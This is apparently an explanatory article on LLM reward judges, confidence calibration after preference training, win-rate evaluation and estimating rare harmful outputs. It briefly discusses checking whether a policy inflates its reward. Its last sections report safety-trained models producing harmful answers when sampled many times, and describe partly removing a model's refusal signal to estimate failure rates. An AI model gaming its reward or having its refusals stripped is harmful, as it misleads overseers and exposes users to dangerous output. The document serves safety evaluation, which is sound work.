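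Each run used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 maths problems for 100 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. Final accuracy was the share of the 500 problems in MATH500 on which the trained model's answer matched the reference answer. One control run used random rewards, because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are meaningless. Another used the answer key. A third used the original Qwen3.8-27B as the judge and applied the same averaging and Platt scaling to its probabilities for the two option letters.

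| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Original Qwen judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The gain of 4.65 percentage points with the FuturixAI judge is clearly larger than chance, and the random-reward run shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't account for it. The judge worked about as well as the answer key, without seeing any reference answers. This is useful for subjects that have no answer key, though the result comes from a single run with a small policy and a much larger judge.

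Calibration did not deteriorate as the policy changed. On the 25,600 answers sampled during each run, the expected calibration error was 0.074 for the FuturixAI judge and 0.141 for the original Qwen judge. The FuturixAI judge scored answers too low by 0.04 to 0.06 on average throughout the run, so there was no sign of the policy learning to inflate its reward.

The experiment doesn't show that better calibration improved the policy. The policies trained on the two judges differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor don't claim that either is better. Even a clear difference could have come from better ranking, because the FuturixAI judge also ranked answers more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.956 compared with 0.943 for the original. When only one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time,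 compared with 52% for the original. A new output layer trained on the original model's internal states didn't close the gap on three of four benchmarks, which suggests that FuturixAI's training changed the judge's ability to recognise correct answers as well as the confidence it assigned to them.

Some calibration errors couldn't have affected this training. It used a version of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of each group of answers and does no further rescaling. If a judge scored every answer 0.1 too low, it would have a calibration error of 0.1, but training with it would produce the same policy as training with a perfect judge. The original Qwen judge's scores were 0.09 to 0.13 too low on average, and some of that error probably cancelled out.

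One could isolate the effect of calibration by training two policies on the same judge, one with Platt scaling and one without. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so any consistent difference between the policies would come from the spacing of the rewards.

### Hard problems and fixed thresholds

An answer key is perfectly accurate, but its rewards can have no variance. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The starting model got all eight sampled answers wrong on 823 of the 5,584 training problems. During training, 57% of the groups of eight were entirely right or entirely wrong, and the answer key gave GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups.

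Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore ran a second experiment on the 1,758 problems where the starting model solved at most three of eight attempts. They added partial credit based on the judge's estimate of how far an answer got before its first mistake. After 50 steps, the policy trained on the judge alone reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the answer key and 75.7% for the answer key with partial credit. These differences were not statistically significant.

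The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the weaker result and propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. But the judge's ranking was also worse here, with an AUROC of 0.89, and the partial credit narrowed the gap in reward between right and wrong answers by design. So this experiment doesn't separate the effects of calibration and ranking either.

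The case for calibration is clearest when a developer accepts answers above a fixed score, because the decision depends directly on the level of the scores. Before Platt scaling, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct 87% of the time in maths, 94% on general knowledge, 91% on instruction following and 74% on code. A developer who accepted all of them would get about one wrong answer in eight for maths and one in four for code. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

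An ordinary reward model is much less suitable for this purpose. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to compare responses. When Agnihotri and Kapoor converted its scores directly into probabilities with a sigmoid, it predicted 0.90 for answers that were correct 47% of the time. It was still more accurate than the FuturixAI judge on RewardBench 2, at 89.4% compared with 85.2%.

### Generative and rubric judges in 2026

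Several leading developers now use language models that write out an assessment before scoring, in place of reward models that only output a number. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. Instead, the policy itself judges responses using a rubric, a written list of criteria. Kimi K3, also from 2026, learns from a judge that writes its own rubric and ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. The report on the earlier Kimi K2, whose judge also compared responses in pairs, listed better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

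A tournament ranks responses, and the developer must then decide how to turn the ranking into rewards. If the top three responses receive evenly spaced rewards of 1, 0 and −1, a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. The judge may accurately estimate how much better one response is, but this information doesn't reach the policy. Best-of-N selection doesn't need it, since it only uses the winner.

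Judges that grade each response separately can have the opposite problem. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models tended to give the same rating to several answers to a prompt. If all eight answers in a GRPO group receive 8 out of 10, the reward variance is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however well the judge can tell the answers apart in a direct comparison. Judges that output probabilities avoid most ties and take less compute to run. The FuturixAI judge reads each answer once for each order of the options. Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer would need to generate 10 to 100 times as much text or more, but they haven't trained a policy with such a judge for comparison.

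## Confidence in answers after preference training

A judge like FuturixAI's estimates whether another model's answer is correct. People who ask a language model a question usually have no separate judge, so it matters whether the model's own confidence reliably indicates that its answer is correct. When a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### Measuring a model's confidence

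Researchers measure confidence from token probabilities, from agreement among repeated samples, or from a percentage that the model states.

Token probability is easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of the chosen option is divided by the total for all the options. It works less well for free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and the probability is split among them. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) avoid this problem in *Know When You're Wrong* by asking the model whether its own answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

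Researchers measure how much a model's answers agree by sampling several answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" belong in one group and "Jessica" in another. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the group sizes. It is zero when all the samples agree and grows as they spread across groups.

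A model's stated confidence can be read without access to its probabilities, but the percentage is itself generated text and can vary between samples. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from a Llama model trained to state its confidence and found different percentages in responses that gave the same answer.

Once someone has marked each answer right or wrong, AUROC and calibration error work as they did for the clinic's patients, with right answers in place of patients who had the event. Calibration error also requires confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of how to convert to that scale can be somewhat arbitrary. If seven of ten sampled answers are Shylock and three are Jessica, the larger group's share gives a confidence of 70%, while Yu and colleagues' formula, e raised to minus the semantic entropy, gives 54%.

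### Early evidence and explanations

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a model trained with RLHF appeared very miscalibrated compared with the pretrained models it came from. The paper attributed this to reinforcement learning's tendency to collapse a model's predictions toward whatever behaviour receives the most reward. A single adjustment to the sampling temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests, but the paper warned that heavier training might cause problems that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

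OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) drew wide attention to the loss of calibration after post-training by publishing calibration plots of the model before and after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It also attributes poor calibration to benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

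Training on preference data can also make models less likely to express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored different phrasings with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with a confident phrase 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. People relied on plain and confident statements at similar rates, 86% and 89%. This suggests the reward model penalised hedging but did not simply give higher scores to whatever sounded most certain. At the maximum sampling temperature, the language models still used confident phrases more often than hedges.

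### Why rewards distort probabilities

Pretraining minimises the log score of the next token, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which is right. A model that gives A a probability of 60% has an average log score of 0.67 (lower is better). Raising that probability to 98% worsens the score to 1.58, because it leaves B only 2%, which incurs a large penalty whenever the answer is B.

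When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model maximizes its average reward by always choosing the answer most likely to be right, rather than by sampling answers in proportion to their chance of being right. If answer A is right 60% of the time and B is right the other 40%, always answering A earns 0.6 on average, while answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.52. A KL penalty keeps the policy from always answering A, but the resulting probability of A need not be 60%.

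DPO's loss is also a log score, but it scores predictions of which response a rater prefers. Xie and colleagues point out that this differs from scoring the probability of the response itself. The loss does not require the model to assign a probability of 60% to an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct.

The log score rewards a match with the training text, so a model can be well calibrated about what people write but overconfident about a popular misconception. Always choosing the likelier answer is not a mistake, but the token probabilities then describe what the model will do rather than how likely it is to be right.

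### Supervised, RL and DPO training on the same data

In March 2026, Xie and colleagues tested this account by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 35,000 examples. The examples covered reading comprehension, common sense, news classification, maths and trivia, and some asked the model to judge whether an answer was correct. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct labels, with the model's own correct solutions for maths and trivia. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. DPO trained the model to prefer the supervised examples to rejected responses. The table shows averages across seven tests.

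| | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training improved both calibration and discrimination by a wide margin. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the calibration error fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, and the detailed results support this explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DPO model's confidence was close to 100% on nearly every question. The calibration error of such a model is roughly equal to its error rate. Here, the calibration error was 0.105 and the error rate was 10.8%.

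Xie and colleagues' detailed results show that DPO also made confidence less useful for ranking answers. They sorted the BoolQ answers by confidence into ten equal groups. For the starting model, average confidence rounded to 100% in nine of the groups, yet accuracy rose steadily across those nine from 65% to 99.7%, so tiny differences just below 100% still indicated which answers were more likely to be correct. After DPO, accuracy levelled off at about 95% from the fourth group upward, so most of those differences no longer predicted accuracy. On maths problems, DPO lowered the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629.

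The experiment has two important limitations. First, Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results show how further training changes such a model, not how the first round changes a pretrained one. Second, the rejected responses for DPO were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for maths and trivia, empty strings. Training a model to prefer an answer to an empty string teaches it little about doubtful answers.

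Poor calibration made it hard to control how often the starting model looked up documents. Xie and colleagues had the model do this for trivia questions whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. For the supervised model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

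### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to follow models from pretraining onward. One series was Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3's developers released a version after each stage of training. In the table, an answer counts as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 95%.

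| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong, as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After RL with checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common. Confident correct answers also became almost four times as common, so the last column is a fairer measure. A calibrated model should get at most 5% of its confident answers wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, but the final model did not.

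Supervised fine-tuning made Tülu 3's calibration worse but improved calibration in Xie and colleagues' experiment, probably because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of question they tested it on, including examples where the correct verdict on an answer was "No". Tülu 3's supervised data was a general mixture of instructions and replies, which does little to train a model to express low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

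Huang and colleagues compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and report that calibration error was 0.02 to 0.10 before tuning and 0.26 to 0.40 after. The direction is more trustworthy than the sizes, because the paper's tables conflict, with accuracy falling after instruction tuning in one and rising in another. The paper also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51, little better than guessing. The 0.51 seems too pessimistic as a general figure, because Yu and colleagues measured 0.84 on trivia questions with an instruction-tuned Llama model, and Huang and colleagues did their repeated sampling on confident errors, which are the hardest to detect with this method. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated 68% of those errors unchanged.

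*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, October 2026) gives better evidence on discrimination. The study compared 12 pretrained models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families with their instruction-tuned versions on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. One measure was the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked about a statement, and another was that probability relative to "False". A third, the likelihood comparison, compares the probability the model gives to a sentence after an introduction calling it true with the probability after one calling it false, without asking the model for a verdict.

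| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Probability of "True" | 0.655 | 0.576 | 0.542 |
| "True" relative to "False" | 0.782 | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| Likelihood comparison | 0.736 | 0.678 | 0.652 |
| **Expected calibration error** | | | |
| Probability of "True" | 0.203 | 0.317 | 0.499 |
| "True" relative to "False" | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.239 |
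| Likelihood comparison | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.088 |

Discrimination fell on every measure, including a fourth that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. Calibration got worse on the first two measures. It improved on the likelihood comparison, but only enough to offset the loss of discrimination, so that measure's Brier score stayed at 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Instruction tuning includes both supervised and preference training, and the study doesn't separate their effects.

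How well confidence ranks answers can also depend on when it is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems and measured their confidence by how concentrated their next-token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, the starting model's confidence predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.59. After reinforcement learning (RL) this fell to 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. Confidence over the complete reasoning was much more useful for the RL model, whose accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% when a majority vote included only its most confident 10% of solutions. The same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4% for a model trained by supervised learning.

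### What a change of temperature can repair

The 2022 result with temperature suggests that preference training may leave the ranking of answers intact and only make the probabilities too extreme. If so, recalibration would be enough, as it was for model two in the clinic.

Temperature scaling divides the model's scores for all possible next tokens by a number T before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose T to minimise the log score on questions with known answers. For two one-token answers, this raises the odds of one against the other to the power 1/T. The 2022 paper used T = 2.5, which turns a probability of 98% into about 83%.

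Temperature scaling exactly reverses the effect of training only if training multiplied all the log-odds by the same number. Suppose a pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, and preference training multiplies the log-odds by 2.5, raising it to 73%. A temperature of 2.5 brings it back to 60%. If raters instead find the wrong answer more persuasive and training lowers the right answer to 30%, the same temperature raises it only to 42%, and no temperature can raise it above 50%. Preference training adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-odds, according to the formula for the optimal policy. This multiplies them by a constant only when reward gaps are proportional to the pretrained model's log-odds.

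A single temperature also can't correct errors that differ between domains, and developers need to fit it on questions like those the model will face (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) therefore favors fine-tuning the model directly on the gap between accuracy and confidence.

Changing the temperature can also affect discrimination, unlike Platt scaling of a single confidence score. It never changes the order of the options for one question, but it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 65%, 17.5% and 17.5% to the three options for one question, and 60%, 40% and 0% to those for another. It is more confident in its answer to the first question. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 49% and 55%, so it is more confident in its answer to the second.

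This helps to explain a result from Lamb and colleagues, who fitted a single temperature for each of the chat versions of Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen2.5. Doing so improved both the ranking and the calibration of confidence based on groups of sampled answers, and it worked better than two more flexible methods. Part of the gain came from replacing a poor default, since earlier researchers often sampled at a fixed temperature such as 0.5, which makes the answers agree more than they otherwise would.

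The optimistic view therefore holds in some cases but not in general. Xie and colleagues' GRPO run left the AUROC almost unchanged, and the order of answers in their starting model survived even where confidence was close to 100%. But discrimination fell under DPO in the same experiment and in all of Srey and colleagues' comparisons, and fitting a temperature afterward can't be relied on to restore it.

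### Adding a proper score to the reward

Instead of repairing confidence afterward, developers can reward honest confidence during training. In a method called RLCR, the model writes an answer and then states its confidence c. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

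p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. That reward is p², which rises with p, so in theory giving a worse answer to make calibration easier does not increase it. This does not hold for every proper score. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% has a reward of zero.

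Rewards for calibration have sometimes reduced accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and tested them on that dataset and three others. They compared a reward for correctness alone with RLCR, Rewarding Doubt (which also trains stated confidence) and their own method, CSR. The table shows averages over the four datasets, and the last two columns are also averaged over the three models.

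| Reward | Llama accuracy | Qwen accuracy | Mistral accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.6% | 33.2% | 42.9% | 0.211 | 0.759 |
| Correctness only | 44.9% | 33.8% | 44.3% | 0.216 | 0.766 |
| RLCR | 40.5% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 0.182 | 0.693 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 38.8% | 33.2% | 29.1% | 0.151 | 0.780 |
| CSR | 43.0% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 0.116 | 0.836 |

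RLCR was about 4 percentage points less accurate than the correctness reward on Llama and 3 points less accurate on Mistral, but almost 2 points more accurate on Qwen. Rewarding Doubt was 15 points less accurate on Mistral. Training for correctness alone hardly changed calibration or discrimination. Confidence means the stated percentage for RLCR and Rewarding Doubt but agreement among samples for the other rows, which weakens the comparison. Yu and colleagues also designed the method that performed best.

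CSR rewards right answers for agreeing with the model's other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Its calibration term is 1 minus the absolute difference between a sample's agreement rate and its correctness. The term is meant to change the answers, so that right ones agree with other samples more often and wrong ones less often, which would explain why discrimination improved so much. It would be an improper scoring rule for forecasts, like the mean absolute error in the clinic.

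RLCR's low AUROC fits a finding by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. They traced the problem to the model's behaviour before training, when Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning pushes each response in proportion to its probability, so a model that says "30%" once in 1,000 answers is barely pushed toward saying it more often. Training instead moved Qwen3-8B's probability among a few high values, which corrected its average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones. On a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only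 9.7% lower.

One remedy is a round of supervised training before RL, with examples spread evenly over the range of confidence. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question in 50 attempts and the result of that answer, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, right answers have a target of 70% and wrong ones a target of 20%, so the average target across all its answers is still 40%. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five RL methods, while accuracy stayed about the same.

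### Calibration on an unfamiliar subject

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained models on proper scores in a setting closer to forecasting. The models were given up to 16 experimental results and output the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. The hypotheses concerned the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes those cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Half in each field were true.

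Without special training, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than that of a constant forecast of 50%. They were underconfident, unlike the models in the studies above. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of specially trained models, which is consistent with the ranking being sound and only the scale of the probabilities being wrong.

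Training also improved discrimination. A version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an output layer trained on the log score reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. Versions that stated a probability in words and were trained with a Brier reward had a lower calibration error (0.032 compared with 0.066) but ranked hypotheses less well.

Igoe and colleagues then trained the output-layer version on two of the fields and tested it on the third. It kept between 26% and 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. They split the score using Murphy's decomposition and found that calibration carried over to the new field but discrimination did not. It makes sense that ranking hypotheses about genetic variants requires knowledge that a model can't learn from drug experiments.

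Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the even split between true and false hypotheses may account for the transfer of calibration. A model that has learned only to keep its probabilities near 50% will be calibrated in any field where half the hypotheses are true. Srey and colleagues' likelihood comparison assumes that half of all statements are true, and its calibration error rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 when they made the mix of true and false statements very uneven. Supplying the correct base rate reduced the error to as little as 0.04 and left the AUROC unchanged.

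## What sampling-based evaluation measures and misses

Win rate, unlike ranking accuracy, is measured on responses that the policy generates. Zhang and Ranganath base their formal argument for win rate on two premises.

### The argument for win rate

The first premise, preference-consistency, applies when there is only one prompt and the policy and the competitor each have one fixed response to it. In that case, the policy's score should rise with the probability that the judge prefers its response.

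The second premise, prevalence-consistency, is that when we combine such cases, prompts, competitor responses and policy responses should all count in proportion to how often they occur. If a policy gives a certain response to a prompt 30% of the time, that response should get 30% of that prompt's weight.

By the first premise, the score in a deterministic case is some increasing function h of the preference probability. By the second, the score in any other case is an average of deterministic scores:

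score = average of h(P(y beats y′ | x))

The average is over prompts x, competitor responses y′ and policy responses y. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the score is the policy's average reward minus the competitor's, so the reward term in RLHF is also a form of win rate.

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy violate the second premise, and a win rate can too. If a benchmark uses only difficult prompts, its win rate applies to users who send only difficult prompts.

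### Objectives that track win rate

Zhang and Ranganath use the same framework to judge training methods. An objective has win-rate-correspondence if any improvement in the objective also improves win rate. Methods that optimise a form of win rate have this property by construction, but with a KL penalty, the objective can also improve when the policy moves back toward the reference model.

DPO lacks win-rate-correspondence, as the earlier example with responses A, B and C shows. Policies one and two had the same DPO loss of 0.49, but policy one mostly generated A and policy two mostly generated C. Suppose A beats a competitor's answer 80% of the time, B does so 20% of the time and C 10%. Policy one's win rate is then 66% and policy two's is 13%. If further training makes A 199 times as probable as B under policy two and leaves C at 96%, policy two's loss falls to 0.46, below policy one's,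 but its win rate is still 13%.

Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses also lacks the property. A policy that always gave the single best response would have the highest possible win rate, but its loss would be infinite if the data contained any other preferred response.

In practice, the methods with better theoretical properties often did worse because they are harder to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well a run optimised its objective predicted performance better than choices that change which policy is optimal. This is partly true by definition, since doing better on a win-rate objective means winning more often. Still, it suggests that improving training may matter more than finding the ideal objective.

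For methods like DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss. Ranking accuracy can't replace win rate, because Chen and colleagues found that the two track each other only while the model stays close to the reference model. But win rates are noisy, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way on 500 prompts. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the one with the highest win rate would look about 3 points better than it was. Developers should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

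### The judge and the competitor

Preference-consistency takes the judge's preferences as given, but some of a language model judge's preferences have little to do with quality. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that comparing two responses makes judges more susceptible to length and tone than scoring each response separately. It also notes that pairwise comparison agrees better with human judgments, so switching to separate scores reduces that agreement.

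Many judges also favour their own writing. *UDA* (2025) compared several models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that self-preference may be part of a broader preference for text that is predictable to the judge. If so, a policy trained on data from the judge's model family could score higher without writing better answers.

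Developers can reduce position bias by running every comparison twice with the responses swapped. Self-preference is harder to correct, because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore separates this legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind. Making that distinction requires an independent measure of quality.

A policy's win rate also depends on the competitor. In the earlier example of three raters whose preferences form a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A policy that always writes A has a win rate of 67% against B and 33% against C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in the judgments of language models, and the ranking of the tested models depended on the baseline competitor. Position bias was a major cause of the cycles.

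The paper recommends a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other, with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the results. This agreed better with human rankings than comparing every model to a single baseline. When models beat each other in a balanced cycle, Bradley-Terry scores rank them as tied, whereas a single baseline would impose an arbitrary order. For 20 models and 500 prompts, a full tournament takes 95,000 comparisons, ten times as many as a single baseline, so the paper also proposes a version that needs fewer comparisons by choosing its matches as it goes.

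This is all consistent with the theorem, which holds for any judge and any competitor, but it means that a win rate is incomplete unless both are specified.

### Why a spread of good answers earns nothing

Prevalence-consistency makes the score linear in probability. For one prompt, with w(y) as the chance that response y beats the competitor,

win rate = sum of π(y) × w(y)

The maximum score is the largest w(y), which a policy reaches by always giving that response. If two responses are equally good, splitting the probability between them gives the same score as always giving one of them. If one is slightly worse, any probability on it lowers the score. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that a person has no strong preference between. That variation is worth preserving, but it doesn't raise the win rate.

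Variety also has practical value when people draw several samples. Suppose policy D always solves 60% of a set of programming problems and never solves the rest, while policy E has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt. With one sample per problem, D solves 60% of the problems and E solves 50% on average. If a user draws eight samples per problem and runs tests to find a correct one, D still solves 60%, but E solves 99.6% on average.

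A developer can handle this case by evaluating the whole eight-sample system. That doesn't help when variety matters across users, as it does for fiction or for matching the views of a population. Zhang and Ranganath's framework allows a KL penalty in the training objective, but the win rate itself still doesn't reward variety.

### Risk-averse evaluation

Linearity also means that a policy can make up for terrible responses with slightly better ordinary ones. Suppose every response from policy F beats the competitor 60% of the time. For policy G, 95% of responses win 63% of the time, and the other 5% win only 3% of the time. Both policies have a win rate of 60%, but someone deploying a medical assistant would probably choose F.

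Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a widely used measure of risk, gives F and G different scores. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the average over the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 5%, F scores 60% and G scores 3%. CVaR satisfies the first premise because it equals the ordinary score when nothing is random, but it violates the second because it ignores all outcomes outside the worst 5%. A risk-averse evaluator can therefore accept preference-consistency and reject the theorem's conclusion.

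An evaluator can partly address this by choosing a function h that falls steeply for responses that nearly always lose, much as economists represent risk aversion with a curved utility function. But h depends only on how often a response loses, which doesn't measure how much harm it does. An answer with a minor error and an answer that helps someone build a weapon may both lose to a good answer every time, in which case no choice of h would separate them. Adding weaker competitors would help only if the answer with the minor error beat some of them.

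CVaR requires someone to choose α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model that can operate at different risk levels, but leaves open how a developer or user should choose the level. It suggests having human evaluators score a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of harm. The trained policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of harm.

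Even CVaR can miss very rare failures. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a CVaR that averages over the worst 5% includes 499 other responses for each harmful one.

### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A harmful response with a probability of one in 10,000 can lower the ordinary win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 samples, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it never appears.

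Finding no failures in 1,000 samples is weak evidence of safety, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3% (the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05). Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a failure. Measuring a failure rate of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million samples, enough to observe about 100 failures.

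These rates matter because deployed models answer so many queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a million queries a day, a rate of one in 10,000 means 100 failures a day, and a rate of 0.3% means 3,000. According to the paper, models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures. Its comparisons also changed when the definition of failure changed, for example to include gibberish.

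In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much an evaluation can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they generated one answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, then drew 10,000 random samples. Ranganath, who proved the win-rate theorem with Zhang, co-wrote the paper.

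| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's own errors could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge's error rate was below one in 10,000, at least on Olmo's refusals. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible.

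### Estimating rare outputs by reweighting

Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper way to estimate these probabilities, using importance sampling. They sample from a modified model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the modification. Each harmful response counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 0.01% and the modified model gives it with probability 10%. Among 500 samples from the modified model, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would usually produce no harmful ones.

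The modified model is the original with the internal signal associated with refusing partly removed. The importance weights vary wildly if the two models differ too much, so the modified model's token probabilities were mixed with the original's, or the original took over after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method is unbiased in theory, but if the modified model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, an estimate from a finite sample will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's parameters.

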